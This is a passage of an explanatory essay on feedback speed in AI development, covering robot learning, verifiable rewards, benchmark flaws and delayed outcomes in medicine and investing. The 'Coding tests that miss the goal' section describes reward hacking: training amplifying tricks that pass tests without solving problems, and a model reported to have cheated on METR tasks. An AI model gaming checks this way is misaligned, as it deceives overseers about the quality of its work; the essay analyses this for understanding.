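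These models can share what they learn from images and instructions because a cup looks much the same through any robot's camera. Google's RT-2 was a language and image model trained to output robot actions directly. Lee (2026) calls it robotics' "GPT-3 moment" in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*. The action format is harder to share because a command to turn the fourth joint by ten degrees produces a different movement on an arm with other proportions. One remedy is to record the gripper's movement, such as two centimetres to the left, and let each robot's software work out the joint angles. Another is to keep joint commands but tell the model which format each recording uses.

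*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Physical Intelligence model that uses both formats. A pretrained network with four billion adjustable numbers interprets the images and text, and a smaller one generates the movements. The training data include demonstrations on many robots, failed attempts, videos of people and general web data. Mixing good and bad examples can ruin a model. If half the demonstrators reach around a mug on the left and half on the right, a model that averages them may hit the mug. The researchers therefore labelled recordings with their speed, their quality from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. When the robot is in use, they ask the model for a fast, high-quality attempt without mistakes. A small world model can also generate an image of what the next step should achieve.

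Physical Intelligence's model folded T-shirts on a two-armed industrial robot on which no folding data had been collected. It succeeded 80% of the time, about as often as experienced operators controlling that robot for the first time, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. This is good evidence that skills can transfer between different robots. But it doesn't show that the model would match operators who had practiced on that robot, who usually do better than first-timers.

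It is less clear how well the model handles new tasks. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) reports that, in a test with a sweet potato and an air fryer, the model succeeded 5% of the time without guidance and 95% with human guidance. The training data contained two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer, and recordings from another lab of an arm putting a bottle into one. The Decoder considers those recordings structurally close to the test, while Physical Intelligence calls them quite different. Ai and colleagues found that the model could follow varied instructions in unseen kitchens and bedrooms, but Exame notes that it could not make toast from a single command.

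### Robots that learn from their own attempts

Physical Intelligence had tested learning from real use a few months earlier. In π*0.6, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) started with a model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. They let it attempt a task and had people mark each attempt as a success or failure. A second model learned from these labels to predict how many steps remained until success.

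This prediction can be used to judge single actions. Suppose the second model predicts 100 remaining steps, and ten steps later it predicts 80. The robot is ten steps ahead of the first prediction, so the actions in between were good. If the prediction had risen to 120, the robot would have been 30 steps behind. The researchers labelled each action as good or bad in this way, retrained the robot's model on all the data with those labels, and then prompted it to produce good actions. When an operator took over to correct a mistake, the researchers always labelled the correction as good.

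The robots made 300 attempts per round at folding T-shirts and shorts, and the first round raised the success rate above 90%. Each attempt was limited to 200 seconds, so a round took at most 17 robot-hours, or just over four hours on each of four robots, plus the time to reset the clothes. Assembling boxes took 960 attempts per round, and after two rounds the model folded and labelled a box within ten minutes about 90% of the time. On the hardest tasks, learning from attempts roughly halved the failure rate and more than doubled successes per hour. In a separate test, the model often folded a shirt with its collar facing the wrong way, and two rounds of 600 attempts raised its success rate to 97%.

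Feedback on this kind of work is fast. An attempt to fold a shirt produces a result within minutes, and a bad fold hurts nobody. But feedback slows as failures become rarer. To get 30 failures to learn from, engineers need 300 attempts at a 10% failure rate but 30,000 at 0.1%. At 200 seconds each, 30,000 attempts would take four robots about 17 days of continuous work. More robots would shorten this, but Amin and colleagues still relied on people to label results, correct mistakes and reset the scene.

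The longest runs were impressive but are weak evidence of a low failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours. At 200 seconds per drink, that is 234 drinks. With a 90% success rate, about 23 would have failed or taken too long. Another robot folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. If each item took 200 seconds, it folded about 36. Even 36 successes in a row would only put the failure rate below about 8%.

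Robots can also learn from other robots' attempts. Ai and colleagues trained their 2026 model partly on records from models that had practised in this way. Without further training on each task, it matched the specialised versions at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes.

By October 2026, Physical Intelligence was offering its newest model to other companies, which send in their own recordings and receive an adapted version. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a wheel loader in Utah that runs with nobody inside and fills dump trucks commercially, and a team that taught a robot to smooth metal parts after four days of revisions. Another partner, Weave, uses Physical Intelligence's models to fold clothes in a San Francisco laundry. But customers still have to test robots on site and deal with failures, as 中村 (2026) notes in *AIの土台を作る企業、現場で育てる企業*.

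### Generalist's results

Generalist pretrains its models on recordings of people and then adds about one hour of robot data for each task. It published success rates for three tasks.

| Task | GEN-0 design without pretraining | GEN-0 (November 2025) | GEN-1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
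| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The step from 19% to 64% is a clean comparison, unlike the headline results for driving models, because both versions share a design and differ in pretraining. It is also evidence against Goldberg's assumption that a large data set must contain robot commands. The step from 64% to 99% has several possible causes. Generalist nearly doubled its data and changed its training methods, and GEN-1 learns from its own attempts. The company had earlier found that the error in predicting the next action falls in a regular way as pretraining data increase. As with driving, better prediction does not guarantee proportionally fewer failures.

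Generalist also shows GEN-1 folding 200 boxes and packing 1,800 blocks in a row without human intervention. A robot with a 99% success rate has about a 13% chance of completing 200 tasks in a row, so a company that filmed several runs could easily get one without a failure. The robot's chance of completing 1,800 in a row is about one in 70 million. Block packing must therefore be far more reliable than 99%, unless the run included failures that nobody stepped in to fix. Generalist acknowledges that some tasks it tried did not reach 99% and that some uses need a success rate above 99%.

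Robots are less reliable at newly learned skills. GEN-1.5, released in August 2026, attempts a task after one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds. Bai (2026) reports in *Il robot impara gesti osservando per pochi secondi* that it averaged 59% on ten short tasks, and 83% after brief training on five minutes of data per task. Xataka's *Hasta ahora había que entrenar a un robot para cada tarea nueva* reports that journalists from Wired saw this inconsistency.

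### Failures per day

How often a robot with a 99% success rate fails depends on how many tasks it does in a day. GEN-1 folds a box in 12.1 seconds, so a robot that folded at that speed without pausing would handle about 7,140 boxes a day and, at 99% success, fail on about 71 of them. A household robot might do 50 tasks a day, which at the same success rate would mean about one failure every two days.

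| Success rate | Failures in the factory | Failures in the home |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 714 a day | 5 a day |
| 99% | 71 a day | 1 every 2 days |
| 99.9% | 7 a day | 1 every 20 days |
| 99.99% | 5 a week | 1 every 200 days |

Whether 71 failures a day are acceptable depends on how much disruption each one causes. If a worker can clear a bad box in a minute, one person on duty could look after up to 20 robots. But if each failure stops the production line for ten minutes, the line is down for about half the day.

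A factory can check such a robot quickly. By the rule of three, showing that it fails less than once a day requires folding about 21,400 boxes in a row without a failure, which takes three days. Showing that robots rarely injure people in homes takes far longer. Suppose a regulator wants evidence that household robots seriously injure someone less than once in 10,000 years of use. That requires 30,000 years of combined use without such an injury, or 30 years in 1,000 homes with one robot each. With 100,000 homes it would take less than four months, but 100,000 families would be living with a robot whose safety was unproven.

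### Whether to collect data first or put robots to work first

According to The Robot Report, technology leaders such as Elon Musk and NVIDIA's Jensen Huang expect large data sets to make humanoid robots widely capable within a few years. Goldberg thinks companies should first combine learned models with conventional engineering, such as software that calculates a safe path for an arm from geometry and physics. Engineers can test and repair each part separately, which helps a robot become reliable enough for a paying customer. The robot's work then produces data for learning the next skill, as in Waymo's data flywheel.

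His main example is Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, whose machines sort packages. Over four years they sorted more than 100 million packages and recorded 22 robot-years of data. That is about 520 packages an hour for each machine, which drops a few of them. Three drops an hour would mean a success rate of about 99.4%, little better than GEN-1's on its three tasks. That rate is enough for Ambi because a person can help and a dropped package usually does little harm.

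Ambi shows that conventional engineering can get a robot into paid work without near-perfect reliability, but it is weaker evidence that this is the fastest way to collect data. Ambi's 22 years of data amount to about 193,000 hours, whereas Generalist added about 230,000 hours in five months by recording people. Goldberg also doubted that investors would wait long for general-purpose robots. Yet Physical Intelligence was in talks at a valuation of about $20 billion before it had any revenue, according to *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026).

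Ambi's hours do have an advantage over data from wearable pincers, which cannot record a robot's own failures. They show how a robot fails at a customer's site, at working speed and with whatever packages arrive. The results so far suggest that broad data can bring a model to a useful level on simple tasks, and that learning from its own attempts then removes many of the remaining faults. It is still unclear whether conventional engineering would remove those faults sooner. To find out, a company could run the same pretrained model with and without conventional planning software in the same warehouse and count the failures over several months.

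The developers of general models are also moving towards real use. Physical Intelligence and Generalist opened waiting lists for outside access on 13 October 2026. Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal* predicts that customers' experience will feed back to the developers, and Physical Intelligence says that wider use helps it learn how to improve its models. If customers share their failures as well as their successes, a model maker could learn from many workplaces at once without building a business in each.

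## Choosing a feedback signal: quick checks and slow outcomes

A robot can learn to fold shirts from its own attempts because a person can see within minutes whether each one worked. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check a proof or test a program in seconds. Developers call this kind of quick, automatic signal of success verifiable feedback. It reduces W, the wait for outcomes and repairs in the formula for total time, to almost nothing.

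### Learning from automatic checks

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding successful behaviour. With verifiable feedback, a typical round has three steps:

1. The model makes several attempts at a problem, say 16, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. In mathematics, the program may compare the answer with a known one, or a proof assistant such as Lean may check every step of a proof. For software, it runs tests.
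3. The training process adjusts the model to make passing attempts more likely and failing ones less likely.

In a common version, the weight of attempt i in the adjustment is

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

where rᵢ is its reward and r̄ is the average reward of the group. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, each of those has a weight of +0.75 and each of the others −0.25. If all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would get at least one pass in only about 15% of such groups, so the method works best on problems that the model can already solve some of the time.

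The reward also applies to the whole attempt. If the program checks only the final answer, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound argument.

### Delay, noise, cost and fidelity

Signals differ in how long they take, how much chance affects them, what each trial costs, and their fidelity, meaning how closely they match the real goal.

| Task and signal | Delay | Noise | Cost of a trial | Fidelity |
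|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problem, known answer | Seconds | Very low | Computing | High for the answer, lower for the reasoning |
| Software change, automatic tests | Seconds to minutes | Low | Computing | Depends on what the tests cover |
| Shirt folded by a robot, human label | Minutes | Low | Robot time and a helper | High |
| Freelance project, human reviewer | Hours or days | Moderate, since reviewers disagree | A reviewer's time | Fairly high |
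| Tutoring program, exam a year later | A year | High | A pupil's year | High if the exam is a good one |

Noise determines how many trials a developer needs to tell whether a change helped. Let σ be the standard deviation of a single result and δ the true improvement. For an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, with a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists, each version needs about

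n = 16σ²/δ²

trials. The number grows with the square of σ/δ, so an improvement half as large takes four times as many trials to detect.

Suppose a change raises a coding system's success rate from 50% to 55%. Then σ is about 0.5 and δ is 0.05, so each version needs 1,600 trials. If each trial takes a minute, 100 computers can run all 3,200 in 32 minutes. Testing a change that raises the share of pupils who pass an exam from 50% to 55% also takes 3,200 trials, but each trial requires a pupil and the results take a year. In that year, the coding team could make about 16,000 such comparisons, using the results of each to design the next. With enough pupils, the tutoring company could test many changes at once, but it would have to wait a year before using the results to design new ones.

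Extra trials reduce the effect of noise but don't improve fidelity. If the exam rewards memorised phrases, a program that teaches those phrases will look better however many pupils take part.

### The verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to the ease of verifying the results. He also predicted that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. The ideal task has five properties: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the result of the check closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked rather than only passed or failed.

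Many tasks, such as solving a sudoku, are much easier to check than to do. Others are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it is healthy. Wei points out that preparation can make checking easier, as when a teacher writes an answer key or an engineer writes tests before anyone attempts the task.

Wei expects the law to hold because quick, informative checks let a network learn from many updates. The method described above supports this reasoning. His evidence from past benchmarks is weaker. He observes that AI has solved most of them and that nearly all the popular ones are easy to check. But researchers choose benchmarks partly for that reason, so the record contains few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. The prediction is also hard to refute, because someone can always say that an unsolved problem has no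 solution. Wei's timescale makes it more testable, since he expects AI to solve any solvable problem with all five properties within a few years.

### FrontierMath and freelance work

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, and a computer scores the answer. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, the best score was about 5% when Epoch launched the set in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the rounded figure of 98%.

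| Model | Score | Problem set |
|---|---|---|
| Best at launch, July 2025 | about 5% | original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | original |
| Claude Fable 5 | about 88% | corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | corrected |

In June 2026, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Digital Applied (2026) reports that all scores rose while rankings stayed similar, which suggests that the errors had penalised correct answers. But the correction cannot explain most of the rise in scores since launch. The best model at launch solved two or three problems. Even if it had also deserved credit for all 12 corrected problems, it would have scored only about a third on the new set.

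OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, along with their solutions. Epoch AI withheld the other 20. If OpenAI's models had learned the answers, they should have done better on the 28 problems, but GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those and 55% of the withheld ones, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. This is some evidence against leaked answers, though the samples are small and GPT-5.4 Pro is an earlier model than Astra.

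Freelance work is slower to judge. The Remote Labor Index uses 240 real projects worth $600 each on average. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the score is the share of projects where the AI's version is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score rose from 2.5% at the index's release to 15.8% less than eight months later, though The Decoder gives 16.1%. Better software around the models may account for part of the increase.

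Claude Fable 5 set that record too, so the same model scored about 88% on problems that a computer can check and 16% on projects that people have to judge. This fits the law's general direction, but whether AI improved faster at mathematics depends on how one measures progress. The FrontierMath score rose by 75 percentage points from GPT-5 Pro to Fable 5, while the best freelance score has risen by 13 points since the index's release. Yet both scores grew between six- and sevenfold. The freelance projects may simply be harder for AI, and these figures don't show that ease of training is precisely proportional to ease of checking.

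The freelance index may even understate the difference between quick and slow feedback. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) note that the index's projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not mean that AI could do a freelancer's whole job.

### Data, investment and difficulty

Companies may also make faster progress in some fields because they spend more on them. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) discusses whether scores in different fields rise together because of a general ability that improves them all, or only because developers buy training data for each field.

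Mathematics and programming are a useful comparison because work in both can be checked automatically. On Epoch's indices, GPT-6 Astra leads in mathematics with 170, but it scores 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that Claude models have tended to do better in software than in mathematics, relative to their overall level. Ease of checking does not explain why the two companies' models have opposite strengths, but differences in training data or priorities could.

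A perfect check is also not enough if a model hardly ever produces a solution that passes. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 mathematical conjectures that were open in August 2026. Lean can check any proposed proof or disproof, yet GPT-6 Astra solved only two of the problems (3%) with a budget of $300 each. This shows that difficulty matters separately from checking, since if a model were trained on such problems, every attempt in most groups would fail. The result doesn't refute Wei, whose prediction has years to run.

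Skills learned with quick checks might still carry over to slow fields. Epoch AI reports that models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that developers probably did not train them on. It remains uncertain how well skills carry over to tasks that are harder to check. If they carry over well, a developer could do much of the training for high-stakes uses on tasks with fast feedback.

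### Coding tests that miss the goal

Software tests are among the best quick checks, but they can reject good work and accept bad work. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, has 500 real bugs and feature requests from public projects. For each one, a model is given a description of the problem and writes a code change that must pass hidden tests.

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a review of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently. Engineers reviewed the problems, and the paper reports serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one problem, the tests required a specific function name that the description never mentioned. In another, the tests checked for three repairs when the description asked for one.

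That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model working only from the descriptions could be expected to score little more than 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. But some models had information beyond the descriptions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one of them included a detail from the software's later release notes. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some original problems or fixes from memory.

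OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, instead. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% over eight months, starting before the recommendation. After another audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks were broken, and the company withdrew the recommendation. If that estimate is right, the best model passed broken tasks that made up at least a tenth of the benchmark. It may have passed some because the tests accepted incomplete work, and others by guessing or remembering a requirement that the description left out.

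A flawed check does more damage in training than in measurement, because training makes whatever passes more common. Suppose 99% of a model's attempts are genuine and pass 60% of the time, while 1% use a trick that passes 95% of the time without solving the problem. In each round, developers train the model to imitate only the attempts that passed. The ratio of tricks to genuine attempts then grows by a factor of 0.95/0.6, or about 1.6, per round.

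| Rounds of training | Attempts that use the trick | Attempts that pass | Problems really solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 60% | 59% |
| 10 | 50% | 78% | 30% |
| 20 | 99% | 95% | 1% |

The example assumes that honest attempts never improve and that nobody repairs the check. Real training is less extreme, but the measured score can still rise while the work gets worse. METR's trouble measuring GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks, shows that the score and the quality of the work can diverge in practice.

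### More code, but few more releases

Correct code is only a step towards software that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier, to avoid a comparison group with undetected AI use. The table shows the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

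| Measure | Level after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

They also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen moderately, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four.

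Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to people, who still have to review changes and manage releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simple production formula with that elasticity and equal weight on both, output is

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the amount of code and H the human effort. If both start at 1, doubling X raises Y by about 21%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

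The study is therefore not evidence that AI-written code passes its tests but fails in use. The researchers measured quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads, and could not tell whether new apps had few users because the apps were poor or because people had not discovered them. They also left out most software that companies write for themselves. Still, anyone who measured success by commits would have greatly overestimated the benefit. Releases and use are closer to the goal, but they take longer to observe.

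### Rubrics, model judges and simulated users

Developers try to bring quick feedback to slower fields by replacing the real outcome with a judgement that is available sooner. One method is a rubric, a list of criteria written by experts. If criterion i has weight wᵢ, and cᵢ is 1 when an answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the score is

s = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

A rubric for a legal memo might give points for citing the right statute and noting the filing deadline. But if the expert who wrote the rubric forgot to penalise invented cases, a memo full of them could still get the top score.

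Expert grading works best in fields where people have long judged each other's work. Official judges at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad graded AI solutions by the same standards as human ones, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) recommends similar arrangements with law reviews and scientific conferences. But expert grading is expensive. OpenAI describes its GDPval benchmark, in which trained reviewers grade professional work, as resource-intensive, and training a model may require far more judgements than a benchmark does.

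A model can do the judging much more cheaply. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts that documents will come with a checklist showing whether several AI models found them accurate and logically consistent. Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three models each wrongly accept 10% of bad documents, all three will accept one bad document in 1,000 if their errors are independent, but one in ten if they make the same mistakes.

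The audit of SWE-Bench Pro also tested models as judges, because OpenAI had both AI agents and engineers look for faulty tasks. The agents could run the code, and a researcher made the final decision on their findings. This process marked 200 tasks as broken, while the engineers marked 249. The largest difference was in tests that let incomplete work pass, which the engineers found in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. Missing this fault is worrying because training would reward incomplete work. The engineers could consult the agents' analysis after forming their own view, so the comparison may overstate how well the two agree.

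Another substitute is to have a model play the customer or patient, so that a developer can test thousands of conversations without waiting for real people. Researchers in the Oxford trial of medical chatbots also tried simulated patients, but these did not predict the failures they saw with human volunteers. A simulated patient may describe symptoms more completely than a person does, which would hide the problem that made the chatbots unhelpful.

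Better ratings may also fail to produce better outcomes, as the randomised trial at Penda's clinics suggested. The model in that trial had not been trained to please the expert reviewers. Such training could widen the gap between ratings and outcomes if the model learned what impresses reviewers instead of what helps patients.

A developer can limit this risk by training on the quick signal and having people examine a random sample of the results that passed. In the example of the trick, about five of the first 300 passes would be false, so a careful audit would almost certainly catch the problem before training made it common. If the auditors found no false passes among 300, they could use the rule of three to estimate that the rate was below about 1%. They would have to repeat the audit as training continued, because each round changes the model's behavior. This works for software, where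 an engineer can examine a suspicious change in an afternoon. If a false pass becomes visible only after a year, as with the tutoring program, the audit takes a year too, and by then the developer may have replaced the system many times.

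## Learning from delayed and confounded outcomes in medicine, policy and investment

In medicine, public policy and investment, results can be misleading even after they arrive, whereas a tutoring company that waits a year for exam results does learn which pupils passed. Two of the obstacles, confounding and selective labels, remain no matter how many records a developer collects.

Confounding means that treated and untreated cases differ in some way that also affects the outcome. Suppose a drug raises the death rate among both mildly and severely ill patients. Doctors think it too harsh for the severely ill, so they give it mostly to the mildly ill.

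| | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Mild illness | 36 of 900 (4%) | 2 of 100 (2%) |
| Severe illness | 25 of 100 (25%) | 180 of 900 (20%) |
| All patients | 61 of 1,000 (6.1%) | 182 of 1,000 (18.2%) |

Overall the drug seems to cut deaths by two-thirds, because most of the people who took it were not very ill to begin with. A system that learned from the bottom row would recommend the drug to everyone, and a thousand times as many records would only increase its confidence in that recommendation. An analyst who compares equally ill patients will see the harm, but she can't make that comparison if doctors judged severity by eye and didn't record it.

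Decision makers see the outcome only for the option they chose, which is known as the selective labels problem. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) faced this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* when comparing an algorithm with judges who decide whether to jail defendants before trial. Court records show which released defendants committed crimes, but not what the jailed defendants would have done if released.

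*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same difficulty at a company that made small loans. Suppose loan officers approved 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 48 of the 600 defaulted. An AI system would have approved 500 of the same people, of whom 25 defaulted, and 100 people the officers turned down. Nobody knows whether those 100 would have repaid, so the system's default rate could be from 4% to 21%, compared with the officers' 8%. The range would be just as wide with a million applicants in the same proportions.

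### Why Epic's sepsis tool failed

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a US supplier of hospital software, released a tool in 2018 that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it by 2021, when *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues) compared the tool's scores with patients' outcomes in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

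Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The tool missed 67% of these cases, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only 183 of its correct alerts were for patients whose doctors had not given antibiotics promptly, or about one useful alert for every 38 stays with an alert.

A common measure of sepsis prediction tools is the area under the curve, the chance that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Random scoring would give 0.5. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 for its tool, while Wong and colleagues found 0.63.

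The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the difference between the tool's claimed and measured accuracy to how Epic defined the outcome. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and set its onset as the time when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In such data, an alert that arrives as the doctor orders antibiotics counts as a success even though it comes too late to help.

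Narayanan and Kapoor blame the tool's use of antibiotic prescriptions as an input. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, list this as one possible cause, alongside the billing codes and poor transfer between hospitals. None of the three is a shortage of cases, and the tool had been in heavy use for three years when the Michigan study appeared. But a hospital's records do not flag sepsis cases that everyone missed, so someone had to redefine the outcome and go back through the records.

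In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis tool, which hospitals can adjust with their own past records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Its area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original tool at the same hospitals. At a setting that caught 60% of cases, 13–26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. If each high score counted as a separate alert, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within 12 hours.

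The tool's own alerts may have made these results look better than they should. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both. Sepsis rates did not change after the hospitals switched versions, which makes a large bias less likely. The study was not designed to test whether the tool saves lives, so this was still unknown for the new version eight years after the first release. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version.

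### Five years of a breast-screening trial

Random assignment removes confounding because chance alone decides who gets the new system. Researchers in Sweden used it in MASAI, a trial of AI in breast screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read each scan. In the AI group, software assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas.

| Date | Event or result |
|---|---|
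| April 2021 | First women enrolled |
| December 2022 | Last of 105,934 women enrolled |
| 2023 | Interim result: 6.1 cancers found per 1,000 women with AI, 5.1 without |
| Between 2023 and 2026 | Later analysis: 6.4 found per 1,000 with AI, 5.0 without |
| January 2026 | Interval cancers: 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI, 1.76 without |

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the interim figures cover the first 80,033 women and that the difference fell just short of statistical significance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the later analysis found a 29% increase in detection and a 44% reduction in the radiologists' reading work.

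Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed anyone, so finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit. A better measure is interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Swedish women are invited every 18 months to two years, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, so this outcome takes about two years to observe however many women take part. Enrolment took 20 months, and the result appeared more than three years after enrolment ended.

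In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report that the interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate with standard screening (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). They had decided in advance to accept the AI if the rate was no more than 20% higher, and it met that criterion. AI-supported screening also caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, with no more false alarms.

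Kohli (2026), in *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening*, writes that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%, but the confidence interval extends to an 18% increase. There were only about 82 of these later diagnoses, called interval cancers, in the group screened with AI and 93 in the other group. By the sample-size formula n = 16σ²/δ², researchers would need about 600,000 women in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of that size. Showing that fewer women die of breast cancer would take even longer.

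### When an early measurement points the wrong way

To avoid such waits, researchers often use a surrogate outcome, an early measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters. In MASAI, the cancers found in the first year were a surrogate, and they were consistent with the later result. But surrogates can also fail badly, as a trial of heart drugs in the 1980s showed.

Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppress the extra beats, so doctors hoped they would also prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether they did. Researchers first gave drugs to 2,309 patients. The drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them, and the researchers then randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo.

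The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) covers an average of ten months of follow-up. Of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide, 56 died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). That is about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The final count, according to NEJM Journal Watch, was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

The researchers had excluded patients who failed the surrogate test, so a system that learned from heart recordings alone would have counted the drugs as a success in every patient compared. A measurement that predicts death can still be a dangerous target, because a treatment can also affect patients in other ways. If suppressing the extra beats prevented one death per 100 patients, the drugs must have caused five or six others.

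Researchers can test a surrogate by checking whether treatments that improved it in past trials also improved the final outcome. But this requires trials that ran long enough to measure that outcome, and the relationship may not hold for a new kind of treatment.

CAST needed less time than MASAI because the harm was so large. Enrolment began in June 1987, and the researchers stopped both drugs in April 1989, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. Slow feedback is therefore a bigger obstacle to detecting small improvements than to detecting large harms.

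### How long an investor has to wait

An investor has an unambiguous outcome and a new figure every day, yet may wait decades to learn whether a strategy works. Let μ be the strategy's average yearly return above that of a safe asset, and σ the standard deviation of that return. The Sharpe ratio is S = μ/σ. Over T independent years, chance makes the average return vary by about σ/√T. Dividing the average by this margin gives the t-statistic, which measures how far the result is from what luck would produce:

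t = μ / (σ/√T) = S√T

The time needed is T = (t/S)². A t of 2 is a common minimum for taking a result seriously, and 3 is a stricter one.

| Yearly Sharpe ratio | Years to reach t = 2 | Years to reach t = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 36 |
| 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.25 |

These are the times at which a strategy reaches the threshold on average, so about half of equally good strategies would still fall short. A strategy with a ratio of 0.5 needs 32 years to have an 80% chance of reaching t = 2. Using daily returns doesn't shorten these times. With 252 trading days a year, there are 252 times as many observations, but the daily ratio is smaller by a factor of √252, and the two effects cancel.

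Making more independent bets shortens the wait. If each bet has a ratio of 0.05 and the strategy makes 100 a year, the yearly ratio is 0.05 × √100 = 0.5, and reaching t = 3 takes 36 years. With 10,000 bets a year, the ratio is 5 and the wait is just over four months. Rapid trading can therefore provide quick feedback, while a fund that makes a few large, long-term investments may not gather enough evidence within its manager's career. These estimates assume that the strategy keeps working, but other traders may copy it or adapt to it.

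An investor who tests many strategies needs stronger evidence before trusting the best one. A worthless strategy has about a 2.3% chance of reaching a t-statistic of at least 2 by luck. Among 100 independent worthless strategies, there is about a 90% chance that at least one will reach it, and the investor would pick that one.

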